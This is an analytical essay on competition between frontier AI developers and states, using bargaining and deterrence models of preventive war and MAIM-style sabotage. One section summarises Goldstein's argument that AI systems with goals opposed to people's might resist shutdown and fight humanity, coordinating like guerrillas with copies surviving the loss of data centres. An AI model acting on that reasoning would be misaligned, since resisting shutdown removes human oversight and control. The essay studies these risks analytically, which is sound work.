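A company can progress faster without its lead growing, and AI may not account for all of the speedup. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the OpenAI figures: the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The data fit this reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then a huge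 leap to GPT-6.2.

Pretraining loss is also a poor measure of who is ahead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Comparing loss between companies is even harder because they divide text into different units and test on different data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but we can't compare it with OpenAI's to measure the gap between them.

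Capability scores are better evidence about leads, and by that measure developers seem to have taken turns. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist separates the scores by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and this put it in front. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which allowed it to catch up and take the lead. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may be partly the same improvement arriving later. If so, some of the best evidence for a runaway leader reflects a follower catching up.

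### What widens a gap

A developer can use its newest model before anyone else can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that the model Astra was probably "our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Astra had made the team so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by about six months. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

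Anthropic tests each new model on how much faster it can make training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with a May 2025 model to about 52-fold in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased. The test covers one narrow task, and gains in output don't translate directly into research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

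Secrecy protects a head start of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes its rivals could close part of the gap just by learning what it knows.

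Money can widen a gap too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a second loop, in which better models bring in revenue and revenue buys more computing power. Competitors can interrupt this loop more easily than the one that runs through research, because taking the leader's customers leaves it with less money for chips. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, at a fraction of the cost.

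### What closes it

The best recent evidence on how far followers lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175. The lag shows no steady trend up or down. The true lag could be longer, because the proprietary developer may have reached the score privately long before releasing its model.

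Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. That needn't mean followers were taking longer to catch up, because the same delay produces a larger gap in scores when the best models improve faster. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A follower that stayed 90 days behind would trail by about 1.5 points at the slower rate and 3.5 at the faster one.

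Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is close to the one in the table's first row, where the leader wins easily. The fortnight in which the top American companies have overtaken one another is close to the lag in the second row. If attacks took about a month, the leading companies' systems might all survive while the open-weight followers' did not. If attacks took a few days, neither lag would be short enough for a follower's system to survive. The comparison is rough, because the lag in the model is between two power-seeking systems, while these figures are gaps between product releases.

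A follower can also catch up by training on a leader's outputs or by hiring people who know which ideas worked. A leak of the leader's weights could remove the lag at once, at least until the leader trained its next model. Hiring may gradually help less, however, if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will understand all of it and the AI copies that do will stay in the leader's data centres.

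Imitation can also make a group of rival systems less durable. Rivals that train on one another's outputs or start from the same open weights are closer behind the leader, but they will probably share more flaws, so a single attack is more likely to work against all of them.

Governments and companies could limit a leader's head start. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) discusses a suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that, for an initial 60 to 90 days, developers should not be allowed to use a new model to build a better one. Patel would also require developers to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it that way, so that rivals could use it in their own research as early as its developer could.

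Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A leader that stops at a limit gives the others time to reach it. But Lorica notes Anthropic's concerns that developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or spend the wait finding better ways to train. A leader that did either might resume with a larger advantage than the limit had taken away.

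### What foreign policy experts expect

In July 2026, CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported the views of more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, law and related fields. Of these, 46 percent expected two to three actors to be able to develop frontier models in 2035, and 54 percent expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Their answers on a 100-point scale clustered towards the two ends, with only 10 percent between 40 and 60. A world of four or five falls between the two outcomes most of them expected. The survey was about who could build frontier models, though, and an actor that can build one may still be too weak to count as a pole.

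Respondents also considered what would change their forecasts. More than 60 percent thought capability would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading developer, or after a serious accident. More than 65 percent thought a major open-source release would spread it. Fifty-three percent thought a war or other conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it, and 43 percent thought a binding international treaty would. CFR suggests that those who chose the treaty may have been thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited the number of countries with the bomb. More than 80 percent rated the likely coherence of AI governance below 50 out of 100, so most of them presumably wouldn't count on shared limits to hold a leader back.

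## When would a rival's rise provoke a first strike?

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading system attacks because it is ahead. A power that expects to fall behind may also want to attack, because it has a better chance of winning now than later.

Wars like this are harder to explain than they look, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rivals don't work out who would probably win, divide what they disagree over accordingly, and avoid the destruction.

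Suppose A and B both want goods worth 10 units. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. A then expects 5 units from a war (6 − 1) and B expects 3 (4 − 1). Any split that gives A between 5 and 7 units is better for both than war.

### Why rivals fail to settle

Fearon's two main answers were private information and the commitment problem.

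Private information, such as the true state of a country's weapons, can leave both sides too optimistic. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 50 percent, A will insist on at least 7 units and B on at least 4, but there are only 10 to divide. Each side gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims. Proving a strength may also remove it, because if A shows that it can break into B's data centres, B will fix the flaw.

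A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. If B is growing stronger, it may sincerely promise A half of the goods forever, but later it will be able to threaten war and demand more. Nobody can make B keep its promise, so A may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a peaceful deal. If two sides are dividing 10 units, each would lose 1 unit by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time, then each side expects 7 units from a surprise attack. No division gives both sides that much. The same is true whenever a surprise attack has more than a 60 percent chance of success. This reason for a preemptive attack would apply to two AI powers that could each disable the other's servers overnight, even if neither was rising.

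### How large a decline leads to war?

A short calculation shows when a preventive attack makes sense. Suppose A and B share one unit of goods in each period. A values each period's goods at δ times those of the period before, so one unit per period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ = 0.9. If they go to war, A takes a one-time loss of c, and the winner gets all the goods from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 now and will fall to p2 in the next period.

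Fighting now is worth p1/(1 − δ) − c to A. If A waits, the most B can offer is the whole unit of goods in this period. From the next period on, B needs to give A only as much as A could get by fighting then, which is p2/(1 − δ) − c. A therefore attacks if

p1/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p2/(1 − δ) − c].

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)².

The table applies this with δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p1 = 0.6.

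| A's chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Left side of the condition | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | War |
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | 0.105 | 0.11 | Peace |

In the first row, B would promise A more than 5 of the 10 units to avoid the war. But A knows that by the next period B will be able to cut A's share to a fifth.

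The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in six steps of 0.05, one per period. No single step meets the condition, so there is no war. B gives A 95 percent of the goods in the first period, 90 percent in the second and so on, and A ends up with 20 percent. A loses as much power as it does in the first row of the table, but slowly enough for B to compensate it.

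Patience makes war more likely. An actor with δ = 0.99 would attack even over the fall to 0.55, because it cares more about the many periods in which it would be weaker. One with δ = 0.5 wouldn't attack even over the fall to 0.3. An elected government may care mostly about the next few years, while an AI system acting for itself might plan for centuries.

The cost of war, c, has little effect in these examples unless it is very high. If c is above 3, A would no longer be willing to fight once its chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, so B could leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth at most the 1 unit that A gets now, while fighting now is worth 6 − c. A therefore attacks if c is below 5, which is half of everything it could win.

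### What a third, fourth or fifth power changes

Each additional power gives the others one more rival whose rise they may fear. If each power had an independent 10 percent chance per year of a breakthrough that alarmed the rest, the chance of at least one such breakthrough in a year would be 19 percent with two powers, 27 percent with three and 41 percent with five.

But a declining power also has more alternatives to attacking when there are several other powers. An ally might keep its chance of winning from falling below 0.55, and then it does better to wait. It can also hope that another power will stop the riser. This is the buck-passing problem again, but here it helps to keep the peace, at least until the riser is too strong for anyone to stop.

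An attacker also has to consider the bystanders. Suppose A, B and C each have a strength of 10, and B is about to reach 20. A strikes, and in the fighting A loses 4 and B loses 7. This stops B's rise, but it leaves A with 6 and B with 3, while C, which did nothing, still has 10 and is now the strongest.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power fears a deep and unavoidable decline. With only two great powers, a declining one may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. With several, it needs to be much stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them, and those that stay out will gain on it. If Copeland is right, several roughly equal powers should be less prone to preventive war than two.

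That advantage disappears if the attacker misjudges what the bystanders will do. It also gives C a reason to encourage the war, for instance by passing A alarming intelligence about B's progress.

### Have rising powers caused wars in the past?

Copeland's account competes with an older one, power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. Organski expected war when a dissatisfied rising power caught up with the dominant one, and thought the rising power would usually start it. *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, examined rivalries between the leading powers since 1860, in periods of about twenty years. War broke out in five of the ten periods in which one rival overtook the other, and in none of the other ten. Germany in 1914 fits both theories, since it was a rising challenger to Britain but feared that Russia would soon outgrow it.

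The best-known recent version is Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison counted sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. The exceptions were Spain overtaking Portugal, the United States overtaking Britain, the Cold War, and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe.

Critics doubt that the list means much. Joseph Nye pointed out that Britain allowed Prussia to create a powerful German empire and fought that empire only half a century later, which could count as one case or two. Wars may also be easier to notice than peaceful transitions. If Allison had missed twelve peaceful cases, the share that ended in war would be 43 percent instead of 75.

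Lebow rejects the theory altogether in *The Past and Future of War* (2010). He compiled a list of 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one dominant, great or rising power, and judged from historical sources why states started them. He attributed 62 wars to standing, meaning a state's rank and prestige, but only 18 or 19 to security (he gives both figures). Rising and dominant powers fought each other in only two of the wars, when England joined France's war on Spain and when China fought the United States in Korea. Both kinds of power were aggressive, but mostly towards weak or declining states.

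The count of two depends heavily on how Lebow classified the powers. He recognised no dominant power between 1815 and 1917, and he classed Germany from 1871 and Japan from 1905 as great powers, not rising ones. So neither Germany's war with Britain in 1914 nor Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 could count. His judgements about motives are also open to dispute. For example, he thought standing mattered most to Germany and Austria in 1914, but gave security equal weight because other scholars disagreed.

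Lebow's evidence on how large wars begin is more useful here. Nine of the wars drew in most of the great powers, and in eight of them the side that started the war lost. In six, the attacker had expected a short war against a weaker opponent and hadn't foreseen who else would join. This counts against Copeland's argument, which relies on attackers thinking about the bystanders.

These transitions mostly took decades, so they resemble the decline in six small steps more than the sudden one, and are weak evidence about what would happen if AI changed the balance of power within months. New nuclear programmes are a closer parallel, because a bomb can quickly make a country much harder to attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but neither did. In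 these examples, governments struck weak targets and spared a large one that could have fought back. Even the successful strikes didn't always solve the problem, since Iraq responded to the 1981 strike by expanding its programme in secret.

### Would a government attack to stop a rival's AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the study, written for the research organisation RAND, they consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reach the same conclusions in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive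 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the study's four variables as the expected shift in power, how well a preventive measure would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The worked condition covers the first and third. For the other two, it assumes that a victory is permanent and that the rival will use whatever strength it gains.

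The condition also suggests one reason a monopolist might be the more dangerous party. Suppose a state with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.5 chance once its rival catches up. A state without AGI has a 0.5 chance now, but would have only a 0.1 chance if its rival got AGI first. With c = 1, both have a reason to attack. But the state without AGI would attack only if war cost it less than 4 units, while the monopolist would attack if war cost it less than 8, because it has more to win by fighting now. However, a monopolist facing several rivals would have to stop all of them, which is harder.

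Beliefs about AGI may matter more than AGI itself, since leaders have to decide how to respond before anyone knows what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president after reports that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Across six runs, participants who thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. The participants formed these beliefs themselves, so general distrust of China might explain both the beliefs and the advice.

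American strategists already discuss the option of attacking. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, urges the American government to rehearse when and how it might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting military strikes. But CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and says that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for talks.

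### What would make a strike more tempting?

A sudden shift in power is the most dangerous kind, because concessions made in any one period can't make up for it. According to the RAND study, as quoted by Clark, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if the change is rapid and the first mover's lead lasts. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that falls behind has time to catch up or make a deal.

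It may also be unclear when the shift has happened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that there is no single threshold for superintelligence that brings supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early. The gap in capabilities is what matters, although a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. A government may therefore panic over a small gap that it could otherwise tolerate if it expects the gap to widen rapidly.

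Secrecy can prevent a first strike or provoke one. A government won't attack to stop a breakthrough it doesn't know about, but once it suspects that a rival is hiding one, the rival can't easily prove otherwise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The bargaining model partly supports both arguments, since openness reduces errors in judging a rival's strength and speed makes promises harder to keep.

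Rivals have more reason to prevent a lasting advantage than a brief one. But a brief advantage is also dangerous, because the power that holds it knows it will soon decline. That power may attack while it is still ahead, for the same reason as RAND's monopolist.

Attacks that take few resources and are easy to deny are probably the most tempting. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, lists sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations alongside missile strikes. Such attacks may only delay a rival, but a delay can still leave the attacker better off. Suppose a decline would cut A's share of the goods from 50 to 20 percent. Each period of delay then preserves up to 0.3 units for A, so an attack that uses up 1 unit must delay the decline by at least four periods. If secret sabotage uses up only 0.25 units, a single period can be enough.

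### What would make it less tempting?

A strike may not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Spreading AI work over many well-protected sites would make an attack harder still. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should invest in this resilience whatever course AI takes. Mueller acknowledges that such defences are expensive and that an attacker can look for whatever they leave exposed.

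A follower may also do better by copying the leader than by attacking it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can, and then use the technology more effectively. Attacking those companies would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Copying makes sense only for a government that expects to catch up in time, so it becomes less attractive if the leader's advantage looks permanent.

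The threat of nuclear retaliation is the strongest deterrent among states. In a chapter for the same volume, Fearon himself argues that AGI won't make nuclear-armed states easy to conquer. To remove the threat of retaliation, an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or have a nearly perfect defence against them. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never fully rehearse. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

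If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce both the reason to attack and the expected gain from attacking. A nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still protect its most vital interests, so its position deteriorates less. Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefits of a strike. In the example where A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, A attacks only if its expected losses from attacking are below 5 units. If a nuclear war would add losses of 100 units and all other losses total 1, a risk of nuclear war above 4 percent is enough to deter A.

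These risks deter only leaders who think they have something left to lose. The calculation assumes that the worst result of waiting is to get nothing. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to destroy it anyway might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, but accepts that fear of one could make a crisis more dangerous and start a new arms race.

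His argument is also about states. AI companies have no nuclear weapons of their own, though the governments that protect them may. An AI system acting for itself might have no such protector, and copies of it could survive the loss of any one data centre. Its rivals would have no comparable history from which to judge how much retaliation to expect.

### Can a rising power promise restraint?

If a country might strike first because it fears what a rival will do later, the rival could try to reassure it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

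They point out that an adversary will fear being destroyed or dominated by the United States only if it believes three things: AI can give one country a decisive advantage, the United States is on track to get that advantage, and the United States would use it that way. If the adversary gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined perceived risk is 12.5 percent. Convincing it that the third has only a 25 percent chance lowers that risk to about 6 percent.

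That could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.6 unless B gains a decisive advantage, in which case A gets nothing. With the same values as before, A attacks if it puts the risk of B gaining that advantage above about 11 percent. B therefore needs only enough of A's trust to bring A's estimate below that level.

The threshold also depends on the number of powers. If three rivals each pose an independent risk of about 6 percent, the combined risk is about 18 percent, so one rival's restraint may do little to make A feel safe. But attacking one rival would also be less useful, because the other two would remain.

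Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to a credible promise. The first is that AI may change what a country has to gain by breaking its word. A public commitment works today because breaking it would damage the country's reputation and perhaps anger its voters. But a government with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation, and voters might not punish it for betraying a foreign enemy. The second is that intentions change. The current leaders may be sincere, but they could become more ambitious once domination was within reach, or new leaders could replace them.

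Patell and Guest's answer to both is to make aggression difficult as well as harmful to the aggressor. Some of their proposals would change the AI systems themselves, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide models' behaviour. Others would change how the government uses the systems and who has the authority to start a war. More speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and shields that would protect other countries. Such measures are stronger than a promise because a later government would have to undo them first. But a government powerful enough to dominate other countries might also be able to undo them quickly, and Patell and Guest concede that reassurance is hard if the adversary is certain the United States will get such power alone.

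American companies, not the government, are developing the most capable models, but that wouldn't necessarily reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on the game of Go as part of American state power. A promise by Washington would therefore have to cover the companies to be believable, and a promise by one company might mean little to a government that expected Washington to take over that company.

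### War between AI systems and people

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people. It considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The last assumption is important because much weaker systems would be little threat, while much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain with people.

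People would be the declining side in such a conflict, as AI systems improved with more data and computing power or began to improve themselves. Both sides would know that a deal based on today's balance of power would soon be out of date. People could therefore have a reason to shut the systems down early, and the systems could have a reason to resist before that happened.

Goldstein adds two other causes of war. People and AI systems may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody fully understands how the systems reason, and there has never been such a war. They may also find it hard to limit a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians because both sides have them and know what sparing them means. An AI system may have neither cities nor civilians, so the two sides may have no obvious limit to agree on.

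Goldstein thinks AI systems that had few rights under human governments might start something more like a civil war than a war between states, and that countries with weak political institutions would be most at risk. The systems could fight without a single AI government, coordinating loosely as guerrillas do.

His proposals address these causes. Better tests of AI capabilities would reduce disagreement about who would win, and building systems that analyse information more like people do might also help. Limits on how fast AI may improve would make a sudden shift in power gradual, the same change that prevented war in the worked example. This proposal probably has the clearest support from the model, but it works only if the limit applies to every developer.

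Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems physical territory, so that both sides would have something to spare, and letting them take part in democratic politics. Both ideas could reduce the systems' reasons to fight but could also make the power shift worse. Territory with chips and power plants on it would make the systems stronger in the next round of bargaining. If every copy of a model had a vote, the model's share of the electorate could grow as fast as its owners could add hardware.

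## When do mutual threats keep the peace?

A power that fears a rival's rise may still hold back if it expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. Deterrence is meant to create that expectation. For it to work, others must be able to detect an attack, identify the attacker, and still have the means to respond afterwards. A power that holds back must also end up better off than if it had attacked.

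Suppose a power would gain 10 units by attacking but lose 50 if the victim retaliated. The victim has a 90 percent chance of noticing the attack, an 80 percent chance of then identifying the attacker, and a 90 percent chance of still being able to hit back. Retaliation then follows about 65 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), so the attacker's expected loss is about 32 units, which is more than it would gain. If the chance of identifying the attacker falls to 20 percent, the expected loss is only about 8 units, and the attacker can expect to come out ahead.

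Now suppose the power also expects to lose 25 units by doing nothing, because a rival is about to overtake it. Before any punishment, attacking then leaves it 35 units better off than waiting would, so even the original threat no longer deters it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state driven by desperation into a disastrous war.

Two nuclear powers mostly meet these conditions, but AI rivals may not. Each nuclear power can see missiles coming and tell where they came from, each has weapons that would survive a first strike, and a government that never launches keeps its country intact.

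### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rival states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD).

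According to this argument, a state that alone had superintelligence might dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI instead, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way.

States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If a state made a bid for dominance, rivals would therefore sabotage its project before it was finished, and a state that expects this won't make the bid.

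A rival might begin its sabotage by secretly corrupting training runs, escalate to overt cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will behave roughly like this anyway. They want states to make this less dangerous by saying in advance what would provoke them, accepting inspections, and building data centres far from cities.

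Under nuclear deterrence, a state lets its rival build and keep weapons but threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop the rival while the rival is still building. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, but sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is a preventive attack.

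Nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's weapons, because then neither can strike first and get away with it. MAIM, by contrast, works only as long as each side can wreck the other's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that this inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace.

### How reliable would the sabotage have to be?

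Suppose a state gets 50 units if it makes no bid for dominance, 100 if its bid succeeds, and 40 if sabotage stops the bid and wastes its investment. It will make the bid unless the chance of being stopped is above 83 percent.

MAIM may be an even weaker deterrent than the example suggests. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that voluntarily gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a failed bid in the example would leave the state with 50 units, the same as not trying, so any chance of success would make a bid worthwhile.

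Rivals could threaten to attack the state's economy or armed forces as well as stop its project. If that would leave the state with nothing, a 50 percent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that moving from denial (making an act fail) to punishment (making the actor suffer for it) carries much higher risks of uncontrolled escalation.

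Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state has to spend resources protecting its project, which slows its research. It may also choose less provocative methods of development, and if it refuses all inspections and negotiations, others learn what it intends. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage threats as a way to slow a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that nobody would make a bid.

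### Can rivals see what they need to see?

Jason Ross Arnold thinks rivals often can't monitor each other's AI progress well enough for mutual threats to keep the peace. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but don't reveal better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress could also come too fast for spies to report it, and they may have to watch a dozen or more companies with several sites each. Spying can also cause a confrontation, because agents who monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

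Even the observable things are hard to measure, as Epoch AI's wide range for Horinger's capacity shows, and easy to misread. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid, and an intelligence agency recognises 90 percent of real bids but wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the projects it flagged would be real bids. A government that waited for better evidence would miss some real bids, and its rival, knowing how nervous it was, might attack first for fear of being attacked.

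Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice. They add that states could agree to inspections.

But MIRI argues that this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, yet the threat is credible only if the government making it can already tell when the rival has crossed the line. That government could instead threaten something easier to find, such as assets unrelated to AI, but this would again be punishment, with the same risks. A misreading does more harm when both governments have sabotage plans ready, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility is dangerous in any race.

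### Would sabotage stop a project or start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Engineers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can also go back to the last good version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI.

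Sabotage could become routine without stopping anyone. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage if the game is played only once.

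Stronger attacks might work better but could also start a war. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A racing state could also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked its project, because the project might then be able to block an attack.

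Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gradual steps would let a state show its resolve and give the other side time to back down. They add that protecting today's projects against every kind of sabotage would take a great deal of time and effort.

Sabotage that only delays a project may still preserve the number of poles. If the leader is some months ahead, a six-month delay could cancel its lead. This would help a multipolar world last, but permanent low-level sabotage would not be very peaceful. It would also do much less for human safety if all the rivals still built dangerous AI a little later.

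In the IAPS review of this debate, Delaney estimated how likely such a delay is. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these multiply to about 25 percent. The numbers are personal judgements, and the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

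### Where is the line?

For Hendrycks and his co-authors, the trigger for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. Companies such as OpenAI are approaching this point gradually, as AI agents do more of their research. A rival would struggle to decide which increase justified an attack, and a developer could keep each step too small to provoke one.

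It might be too late to react by the time AI systems had taken over the research completely. Moving the line earlier creates other problems, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make it much more capable after its main training. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, where monitoring is more practical. States would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

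Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States hasn't specified exactly how it would respond to each kind of attack. Governments can also talk regularly about what worries them, and if that fails, a mild act of sabotage can show that a project has gone too far.

The power grid isn't a close parallel, though. Everyone can see the damage when a grid fails, and only the response is uncertain, whereas governments may disagree about whether anything has happened at all in AI research.

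### More watchers and more mistakes

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, is mainly about the United States and China. With more powers, more rivals could sabotage a bid for dominance. Suppose each rival has an independent 60 percent chance of stopping a bid. Suppose also that each power has a 5 percent chance per year of mistaking any given rival's ordinary project for a bid and attacking it.

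| Powers | Chance that a real bid is stopped | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 84% | 26% |
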